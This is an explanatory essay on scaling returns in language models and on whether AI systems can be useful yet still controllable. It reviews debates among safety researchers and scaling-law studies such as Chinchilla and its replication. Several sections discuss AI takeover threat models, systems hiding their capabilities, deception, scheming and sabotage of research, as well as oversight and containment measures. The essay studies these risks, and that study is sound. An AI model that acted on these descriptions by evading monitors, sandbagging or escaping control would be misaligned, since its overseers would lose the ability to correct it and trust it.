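# Returns to AI scaling and the range in which systems stay useful and manageable

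## Scaling, returns and the range between useful and uncontrollable

Scaling an AI system means improving it by using more computing power or data while leaving the method largely unchanged. Much of the progress in language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, has come from scaling. The returns to scaling are the capability a developer gains each time it multiplies these resources by a given factor.

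As AI systems become more useful to people, at some point they also become more able to act against them. Some researchers hope there is a range of capability in which systems can do very valuable work, including research on AI safety, but are still too weak to escape their supervisors' control. It is an open question whether this range exists, and whether scaling stops within it or continues past it.

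### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. It does this using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are also known as weights. Developers make a language model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes.

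In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, gathered largely from the internet. The network predicts the next piece of text, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The compute of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

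Pretraining lowers the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right piece a chance of about 1 in 20. No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many names could follow "the winner was". The part of the loss that no model can remove is called the loss floor, or irreducible loss.

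After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but does not yet do tasks well. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its successes. The reward may come from people's preferences among answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, also uses compute. Reasoning systems use a lot of it because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also connect models to software that supplies memory, a web browser and other tools, which turns a model into an agent that can pursue a goal over many steps. A model's capability can therefore increase after training ends, through more inference compute or better tools.

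### Why a straight line can hide diminishing returns

When developers plot performance against compute on logarithmic axes, the result is often a straight line. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiplications, so the step from $1 million to $10 million is as long as the step from $1 billion to $10 billion, although the first costs an extra $9 million and the second an extra $9 billion.

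Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, analyzes two scaling charts. In one, from OpenAI's release of its reasoning model o1, accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line against compute plotted on a logarithmic scale. As a hypothetical example, if each tenfold increase in compute added 10 percentage points, going from 40% to 70% would take 1,000 times as much compute, and the last 10 points would account for 90% of the total.

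The other chart comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss or another score to model size, data or compute. Here both axes are logarithmic, and a straight line means a power law: multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For compute C and loss L the relation was roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

An exponent that small makes the curve very flat. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times, and the line on the chart does fall from 6 to 3 over a millionfold increase. It looks steep only because the axes start and stop where the line does. Ord redrew it on ordinary axes, with the required compute plotted against accuracy, and the resulting curve rises almost vertically. A loss floor L₀ flattens the original curve further, since L = L₀ + kC^(−α) levels off even on logarithmic axes.

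Scaling still improves models substantially. The loss is a logarithm, so a fall from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next piece of text from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20, a large improvement in prediction. The Forethought essay also allows that financial returns may grow much faster than technical scores. Progress can look impressive from year to year even as progress per dollar falls. GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-3, and each was noticeably more capable than its predecessor.

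Returns diminish on most technical measures, and always have. For control, it matters whether they become too small to pursue before or after systems reach certain levels of capability. That depends partly on money, because in practice returns are too small once the next gain costs more than anyone will pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion.

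### The threshold and the limit

The usefulness threshold is the capability level at which a system can do the work people want from it, such as speeding up safety research. The manageability limit is the level above which the available oversight and safeguards no longer keep a system under control. If the limit is above the threshold, the levels between them form the useful and manageable range.

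In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar range as a "sweet spot". Frontier systems in it are capable enough to radically improve civilisation's ability to develop AI safely, track the risks and hold back when necessary, but they cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in force. The upper edge of the range therefore depends on those countermeasures as well as on the systems' capabilities.

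The lower end of the range, where a system becomes capable enough to be useful, depends on the job. Carlsmith suggests that helping people to coordinate might require less capability than alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. The same model could then be above the threshold for one job and below it for another. The threshold also depends on how reliable the system must be. Evaluators often report a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, the best systems completed half of the software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but they reached 80% success only on tasks that take 25 minutes. The two-hour figure is the relevant one where somebody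 can easily check the results and discard the bad half, but it may be far too generous for other work.

The upper limit of the range can also move. A model that works on an isolated computer, under a monitor that can stop it, has fewer ways to do harm than the same model with open internet access and a company credit card. Progress in scalable oversight, meaning methods by which a weaker human or AI supervisor checks a stronger system, would raise the limit. Carlsmith points out that AI labour can help build such countermeasures.

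Neither edge of the range is a fixed property of a model. A model's manageability limit depends on which safeguards are used and who operates them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that the most capable system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one that a real company, with its internal disorganization, can deploy safely.

Past the limit, in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", AI systems could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. Disaster is not certain there, but safety depends on the systems' motives instead of the lack of opportunity that keeps people safe inside the range.

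All this treats capability as a single quantity, which the same commenter called an oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. Real systems excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. A system that was superb at breaking into computers but poor at judging research ideas might pass the limit before it was useful for safety work.

### Four cases

Put together, the two edges and the point at which returns fade allow four cases:

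1. Returns fade below the usefulness threshold. Systems stay manageable, and the hoped-for work does not get done, at least by scaling alone.
2. Returns fade inside the range. Systems are very useful, safeguards hold, and nobody has to stop development by agreement, because further spending no longer buys much. Of the four this is the comfortable one.
3. Returns carry on past the limit. The range exists, but developers only pass through it. What they can do with it depends on how long the passage takes.
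4. The limit lies at or below the threshold, so there is no range. Any system good enough for the work is already beyond control. Carlsmith treats this as a live possibility and notes that the ability to disempower humanity might arrive before the ability to help much.

Forecasts of AI progress usually cover only where returns fade. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew up four scenarios for 2030 with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ranging from a stall to an acceleration, and found all four plausible. It compares the stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Airliners are extremely useful at that speed. A halt in AI progress therefore does not show whether scaling stopped too early or in a good place, since that depends on where the threshold lies.

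### How many years the range would last

If scaling does continue past the point where systems can be managed, they will be both useful and manageable only for a limited period, and any safety work that relies on their help has to be done in that period. To estimate how long it will last, we need to measure bigger training runs and better methods in the same unit. Effective compute does this by adjusting compute for better algorithms, so that a twofold efficiency gain counts as twice the compute.

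Let U be the effective compute behind a system exactly at the usefulness threshold, M the effective compute behind one at the manageability limit, and g the factor by which effective compute grows each year. After T years it has grown by g^T. Setting g^T equal to M/U and taking logarithms gives the width of the range in years:

T = log(M / U) / log(g)

Suppose that the limit takes 100 times the effective compute of the threshold. The range then lasts 2 / 1 = 2 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 2 / 0.477, or about 4.2 years, if it grows threefold. The hundredfold ratio is only illustrative, as nobody has measured the real one. The growth rates are at least realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, before any gain from software. Because the duration depends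 on the logarithm of the ratio, even a large error in the ratio has a limited effect. A 10,000-fold range would last only twice as long as a hundredfold one.

Davidson (2023) used a similar method in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would require an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in effective compute, though he thought anything from about one to eight plausible. In his simplest model, effective compute grew by an average of half an order of magnitude a year, so the four orders of magnitude would take eight years. His endpoints differ from the threshold and the limit, but he believed that AI able to automate all cognitive tasks could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted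 to.

Davidson also found that assuming a constant g is too simple. In his fuller model, AI takes over part of AI research, so growth speeds up during the crossing and the best-guess crossing time falls to about five years. Accelerating growth also shortens the hypothetical hundredfold range. If growth is threefold in the first year and tenfold a year after that, the range lasts about 2.5 years instead of 4.2.

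M can also change. If better safeguards multiply the effective compute at the limit by a factor s every year, the denominator becomes log(g) − log(s). With tenfold annual growth and s = 3, the hundredfold range lasts 3.8 years instead of 2, and if s is at least as large as g, systems never leave it. Carlsmith's strategy amounts to changing both terms, using AI labour to raise the limit and restraining the growth of capability where the limit rises too slowly.

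Effective compute is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how fast software improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability, and they range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best estimate is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If compute also grows fivefold a year, that interval implies that the hundredfold range lasts between ten months and two years.

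Even that multiplication is suspect, because some improvements help more in larger training runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the network design behind most current models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much software progress works this way, slower growth in compute would also slow the software gains, and systems would stay in the range longer than the separate growth rates suggest.

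Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the formula. Training experiments and the record of released models show how capability rises with effective compute, and so whether any affordable amount of it reaches U or M. Tests of RL and longer thinking extend that evidence to compute spent after pretraining. Estimates of chips, data, power and money bear on g, as do laboratories' records of how much AI speeds up their own research. Those records also help to locate U, as does evidence of what deployed systems get done. Oversight experiments and incidents help to locate M. Where measurements are missing, the answer to whether M is larger than U has to rest on argument. Theory and expert opinion bear on how far the capability curve continues beyond the tested range.

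## Arguments over whether a useful and manageable range exists

Much of the dispute about the range concerns alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that AI labour may soon greatly speed up the development of more capable systems. If making those systems safe still depends on slow, scarce human researchers, they will probably run out of time, so AI would have to do much of the safety work too. Some researchers doubt that any system could be good enough to do that work and still be safe to use.

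### The case against a range

Joe Rogero is among those who doubt that such a range exists. His post *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (2025) is part of *Against Muddling Through*, his sequence arguing against plans in which AIs do most of the alignment work. The post starts from a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about AIs that outdo the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields. Rogero thinks that this much skill, combined with the speed and ubiquity of today's models, could be enough to take over the world.

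He also thinks that such systems would notice if their goals differed from ours. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities that the AI has to resolve. It cannot ask a human about every trade-off, because there are too many, and to ask about only the substantial ones, it has to judge which those are. A system that can reconcile people's competing values this well can probably examine its own. Alignment research would give it many chances to do so, since the work involves years of thinking about what motivates AIs.

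Rogero makes three claims about weaker systems, partly by quoting a colleague. He doubts that any AI could solve alignment yet be unable to defeat humanity or design a successor that could. He argues that even if some level of capability fit that description, it would be a small target that developers could not safely hit with current tools, and that the leading laboratories would go straight past it in pursuit of more capability.

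The first claim would be in doubt if a system produced alignment results that held up under independent tests but failed to get around its safeguards when evaluators pushed it to try. If both abilities appeared in the same generation of models, that would support Rogero. But a system might hide what it can do. One commenter on the post suggested training a model specifically for a single dangerous skill, such as persuasion. If even that model fails, either it is holding back or its design and amount of compute are insufficient for the skill. In the second case, a similar model trained for something else is very unlikely to have the skill.

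The claim about laboratories is easier to check. It would look false if a leading developer stopped at a useful level of capability for a year or two and spent its compute on safety work instead of a stronger successor.

### Whether a safe system can do enough

An older argument, based on competition between developers, reaches a similar conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made it in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argues that if a careful developer builds a system too weak to be dangerous, other developers will carry on, and within months or a few years one of them will build a system that kills everyone. To prevent this, the careful developer has to use its AI to stop the others, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He does not advocate this, but offers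 it as a slight overestimate of the power required.

People cannot do such a thing unaided now, so the AI must form plans that they could not have formed. Yudkowsky holds that no system able to do this is safe merely because it is weak. He remarks that a sponge is safe, but building a sponge does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He also does not think that people could make the plan safe by checking it first, because if they can foresee all its effects, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field.

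In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of disempowering humanity, but he considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research and demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI can do. He expects AI to be useful for generating ideas, finding their flaws and suggesting fixes well before it can double the pace of AI research. He also argues from experience in research and development that verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field.

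The weak step in Yudkowsky's argument is the inference that people could not think of how to do what they cannot do now. A lot of work remains undone because there are too few people to do it. Thousands of copies of a system no cleverer than its supervisors could do that work, and the supervisors could check the results.

This helps only if more labour can solve alignment. Simon Lermen, another commenter on Rogero's post, compares the problem to an excavation. If the ground is all sand, enough shovelling will clear it, but under the sand there may be bedrock that only breakthroughs of genius can get through. He thinks bedrock is more likely, which would make the range smaller, if it exists at all.

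The results of safety research could help settle this. If AI labour solves the well-defined safety problems but makes no progress on the deep ones, such as how to guarantee that a system will accept correction, Lermen's view looks right. Progress on that problem using systems that plainly could not overpower anyone would favour Christiano. The competitive part of Yudkowsky's argument depends on how closely other developers follow the leader, and on whether demonstrations of danger persuade any of them to slow down.

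### Partial help, then a handover

Greenblatt replied to Rogero in the comments under the post and conceded part of the case. He does not claim that AIs too weak to rebel could fully automate safety research, because AIs that people deferred to on all of it would be able to take over almost by definition. But he thinks weaker systems could still supply a lot of useful labour, which people could use for the narrower task of aligning the first systems good enough to be handed the research.

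Greenblatt also thinks those first systems may be much easier to align than the vastly superhuman ones in many arguments for doom, because they need to be only slightly better than the top human experts. He thinks it reasonably likely that they would not scheme against people even if no one made a dedicated effort to prevent it. He does not call the default course safe, but he expects further work to reduce the risk substantially.

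Only the first of this plan's two stages takes place inside the useful and manageable range. The second begins above the manageability limit, in Carlsmith's "spicy zone", where safety depends on the systems' goals. Greenblatt and Rogero therefore agree that full automation falls outside the useful and manageable range. They disagree about whether partial help is worth much and how hard it is to make the handover safe.

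### What counts as solving alignment

Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Rogero asked whether Greenblatt meant AIs that steer robustly and entirely towards human values and would continue to do so on reflection. Greenblatt said no, and explained that he meant AIs that robustly pursue the intended aims in practice when people defer to them on safety research. They must not scheme, and they must really try to serve people's interests on open-ended tasks whose results are hard to check. For sufficiently powerful systems, he would also require that these aims survive the system's own reflection, which he agrees is probably hard to achieve.

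Rogero doubts that aligning a weak AI is much easier than aligning a superintelligence. He argues that developers know how to train AIs to be competent but not to be good, whether the AIs are weak or strong. To align even a weak AI in his sense, they would have to understand its thinking so deeply that most of what they learned would also apply to a superintelligence.

Someone can define success modestly and still be pessimistic about achieving it. Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that did its pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks current methods cannot achieve even this.

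The deeper disagreement is over whether partial alignment makes AI systems any safer. Greenblatt expects that as developers put in more effort, a system capable of taking over will be less likely to try, so every improvement is worth having. Rogero thinks that better alignment does "basically zero" to make higher capabilities safe until the problem is very nearly solved. If Greenblatt is right, a few years of help from weaker systems could make the handover a good deal safer, but on Rogero's view that help achieves nothing unless it brings the problem to that point.

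Developers can test part of this disagreement by training a model not to deceive, then checking whether the training still works in unfamiliar situations and whether it works as well on stronger models. A benefit that grew steadily with effort and held up in stronger models would support Greenblatt, while one that vanished in unfamiliar situations would support Rogero. But no experiment can safely reproduce the most important case, in which a system really could take over and knows it. Yudkowsky expects some failures to appear for the first time in that situation. Christiano replies that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance, and that if they solve it they can go on to study the other problems.

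### Uneven skills

Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats every skill as a separate dimension instead of placing capability on a single scale. He uses the term Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities for the combinations of skills that deliver much of what people want from superintelligence without making a catastrophe possible. His Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities Conjecture is that people can safely obtain the key benefits of superintelligence from systems in this zone. Such systems would be strong in some skills and weak in others, and each would be useful only in certain fields.

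A made-up example shows how a useful and manageable range could exist if dangerous skill grows more slowly than research skill. Suppose that a system becomes useful when its research skill reaches 60, and unmanageable when its dangerous skill, at manipulating people and breaking into computers, reaches 50. If the two skills are always equal, as on a single scale, the system becomes unmanageable before it becomes useful. But if each point of research skill brings only half a point of dangerous skill, the system becomes useful when its dangerous skill is 30, and stays manageable until its research skill reaches 100. In general, if each point of research skill brings r points of dangerous skill, the range runs from a research skill of 60 to 50/r, and exists only if r is less than about 0.83.

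Mateusz's example is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It would need to read the literature and design and run experiments, but have no talent for persuasion and lack the computing skills to copy itself elsewhere. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already both useful and manageable, since it is very valuable to biologists and could not cause an existential catastrophe on its own. He also notes that OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses, even after instruction. He made these observations in early 2025 and says it is unclear how long such gaps will last.

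Yudkowsky had already given a reason to doubt that such a range exists. He wrote that a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and that the methods that solve the problems people care about will carry over to problems they would rather leave unsolved. Human intelligence offers mixed evidence on whether abilities carry over this way. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but someone with dyscalculia can be poor at arithmetic and otherwise very able.

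The conjecture does not justify the plan that Rogero criticizes. Mateusz rules out automating alignment research as a whole, because the risks are large and people understand the field too poorly to set reliable bounds. He would automate only subtasks that people can oversee or verify. His approach also depends on developers wanting narrow systems, and he says the biggest AI companies do not. Evaluators could test the conjecture by measuring r, which means recording how much dangerous skill a model gains when developers train it for something useful. A low r across several generations of models would support the conjecture, and an r that rose as models became more general would count against it.

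### Capability without power

Developers might also leave a system's skills alone and limit what it can do with them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In the feared loss of control, growing capability first gives AI systems power, and humans then lose control of that power. Narayanan and Kapoor would block the first step, while people who worry about superintelligence usually think nobody can prevent it and so try to give powerful systems the right goals.

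They give several reasons for thinking this feasible. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where AI has left even people with AI assistance far behind. Organisations have many forms of control between approving every action and just trusting the model. They can audit and monitor a system, install automatic cut-offs, and give it access only to what its task requires. Organisations also tend to extend trust in stages. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run anything important.

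If this is right, the range need not end as capability grows, because the manageability limit can rise too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. But they describe only what they see as the median outcome, leave out military AI, and say they do not know what comes after the world they describe.

Trust in stages works well against a clumsy system, but less well against one that behaves only until it has enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and note that developers can look inside a model and use other AI to catch it lying. Yudkowsky thinks a capable enough system could choose its visible behaviour to mislead developers, even about how capable it is. Trust in stages also depends on organisations keeping access narrow when wider access would save them money. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this temptation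 will always exist, but expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discount persuasion tests with low stakes, such as getting someone to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often do that willingly. Their case would be weaker if AI clearly outperformed trained people at either task, or if organisations gave AI systems important work before testing them on less important work.

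### Planning a few steps ahead

A developer can make plans without settling these arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to avoid severe harm from AI. It covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves superintelligence to later research because superintelligent systems would probably have capabilities that nobody has yet thought of.

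They already see severe risks at the 99th percentile, so it is not their estimate of the manageability limit. They say that no single level marks the start of danger, because different harms require different capabilities. They also do not expect progress to stop at the 99th percentile. Like Rogero, Yudkowsky, Christiano, and Narayanan and Kapoor, they know of no fundamental barrier at human level. None of these writers relies on scaling to stop inside the useful and manageable range.

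DeepMind's plan relies instead on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capability should not make large sudden jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. Developers can then test their safety methods on current systems and prepare for the next few increases in scale. They may still have little time, because AI that automates research could make the inputs grow very fast. Shah and colleagues believe that overseers can supervise a system moderately stronger than themselves, even if the same methods would fail with superintelligence. For stronger systems, they would have each generation of aligned AI help align the next.

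That last step requires systems that are aligned. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, had objected to Rogero that people might get useful work even out of AIs that know they are misaligned. Shah and colleagues are less hopeful about this for alignment research, because safeguards may stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm but do not make it try its best, and sabotage is hard to spot in novel research. On this view, containment can keep misaligned systems useful and manageable for work that people can check, but Rogero's doubts still apply to much of the work that matters most for alignment.

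A new model far more capable than forecast from its compute and research effort would be evidence against continuous progress, and a long run of models close to forecast would be evidence for it. The plan could fail even if progress stayed smooth. If oversight got much worse with each small increase in the capability gap between overseer and system, developers could safely take only very small steps, and competitors willing to take larger ones would soon overtake them.

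## Training experiments: how prediction error falls with compute and data

DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity is about general capability, which is hard to measure. Pretraining loss is much easier to measure, and researchers have found that it falls smoothly over a very wide range of compute. They train many models of different sizes or on different amounts of text, record each model's loss, and fit a formula to the results. Developers then use the formula to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat.

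### The first power laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that only store the vocabulary. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They measured each model's loss on pages left out of the training data.

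The loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D and the compute C, as long as the other resources were not holding the model back:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

L ∝ D^(−0.095)

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, doubling the text by about 6%, and doubling the compute by about 3%. The compute law assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each budget. It held across eight orders of magnitude.

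At a fixed number of parameters, the loss varied by only a few percent between deep, narrow networks and shallow, wide ones. The type of network mattered more than its shape. LSTMs, an older design, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books and Wikipedia, which they had left out of the training text. The loss there was slightly higher, but it fell in parallel with the loss on web pages, so the improvement was not limited to web pages.

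They also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. Under their laws, the best use of ten times the compute was a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the extra compute goes into size because the part of the loss that comes from limited size shrinks slowly as the model grows (an exponent of 0.076), while the part that comes from stopping early shrinks quickly with more training steps (0.76). Doubling the size cuts the first part by only about 5%, while doubling the steps cuts the second by about 41%, so size has to grow much faster to keep the two in balance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this split looks odd, since the exponent for data is larger than the one for model size, which suggests that adding data would help more. But the data exponent describes a model that keeps training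 on a limited text until it stops improving, and when compute is the limit, a run should stop long before that.

Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Later models from other companies had as many as 530 billion parameters but trained on about the same amount of text.

### Chinchilla

Two years later a team at DeepMind found that these models were much too large for their training budgets. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The compute of a run is roughly

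C ≈ 6ND

because each token takes about six operations per parameter: two when the network makes its prediction, and four when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. A fixed budget therefore forces a choice between a larger model and more text. The team estimated the best choice in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time. For each amount of compute, they then picked out the model with the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.50 and the best amount of text as C^0.50.
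2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each. Plotted against size, the loss forms a valley, because a very small model lacks capacity and a very large one sees too little text before the budget runs out. The bottoms of the valleys gave exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for text.
3. They fitted a single formula to all the final losses, which gave 0.46 and 0.54.

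Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, and the best amount of training text to compute raised to the power 0.27. For a hundredfold increase in compute, that means a model 29 times as large trained on 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both roughly tenfold.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it over the course of a run, and a model does best if the reduction lasts about as long as the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than shorter runs with their own schedules would have reached. Hoffmann and colleagues think this skewed the results towards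 larger models. Many of the earlier models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best model size does not grow along a perfectly straight line on logarithmic axes.

To test their result, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text rather than 300 billion. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also had a lower loss on every collection of text in a large standard test set, though its larger training set was more likely to include some of the test passages. The team also changed the optimizer and the way text was split into tokens, so the new balance of size and data may not account for the whole gain. Still, getting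 a better model from the same compute shows how much a scaling law can depend on the details of the experiments behind it.

The single formula has become the standard way to describe pretraining:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss floor. The term with N is the extra loss from using a finite number of parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Each term shrinks only when its own variable grows, so a developer who increases only model size or only the amount of text soon gets little further reduction in loss.

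### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With Chinchilla's own 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes 100 times the compute. The size term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the data term by a factor of 10^0.28, or about 1.9:

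L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The total error falls by only about 6%, but the part above the floor halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. The model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% before and 16% after, while a perfect predictor would give it about 18%. The larger run would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the largest runs today.

### The replication

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, an Epoch AI study, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the results from a chart in the original paper, using the position and colour of each dot. They then refitted the same formula, leaving out five runs that used unusually little text for the size of the model.

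The published results already suggested an error. According to the published formula, a model on Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. The reported uncertainty was also far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an estimate that precise would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the DeepMind team probably had fewer than 500.

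They found two causes. The DeepMind team had estimated β at 0.2849 but printed it as 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens of text. The team had also mistakenly averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it found the best constants. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

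The new fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Here is the worked example again with each set of constants:

| Constants | Loss floor | Loss at Chinchilla's scale | Loss with 100 times the compute | Part above the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 0.25 → 0.12 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 1.92 | 1.81 | 0.23 → 0.11 |
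| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 0.16 → 0.07 |

With the new constants, a hundredfold increase in compute removes 56% of the loss above the floor instead of half. But less of the loss is above the floor to begin with, so the total falls by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The printed formula gives a loss of 1.814 after the increase, slightly below the new floor of 1.817. If the new constants are right, no model of this kind could reach a loss that low on this text. The new estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the gap between the two floors is very unlikely to be due to chance.

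The new fit supports the same practical advice as the other two methods, which is to increase model size and training text about equally, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. For training runs above 10^26 FLOP, however, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the data were consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. They also note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that a lower ratio was best for higher-quality text. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) discuss similar disagreements about this ratio in *(Mis)Fitting* and warn that the choice of equation, training set-up or fitting method can change a study's conclusions.

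The ratio also accounts only for the cost of training. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer will then cost less.

### Halving the loss, or the part above the floor

In the worked example, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 100 times the compute. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord gave a figure of a million times the compute, because he used Kaplan's law to calculate what it would take to halve the whole loss.

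Kaplan's law has no floor, so under it the loss can keep halving forever, with each halving multiplying the required compute by the same enormous factor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their experiments, but they wrote that the curve must flatten eventually. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute or data can halve a loss of 1.94, because 0.97 is far below the floor.

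The part above the floor behaves more kindly. If a developer always divides compute in the best way between size and text, that part falls as

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the printed constants, the exponent is about 0.15, and halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute. With the replication's constants, the exponent is about 0.18, and halving that part takes about 50 times the compute. Each halving lowers the loss by only half as much as the one before. With the printed constants, the first lowers it by about 0.12, the second by about 0.06 and the third by about 0.03.

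Ord also notes that in the Chinchilla results, DeepMind's plot of loss against compute on logarithmic axes curves slightly toward worse returns. A loss floor produces this kind of curve in the total loss even when the part above the floor follows an exact power law. So Ord is right that total loss improves more slowly than it would under a power law, but it does not follow that the models are learning the predictable part of language less steadily.

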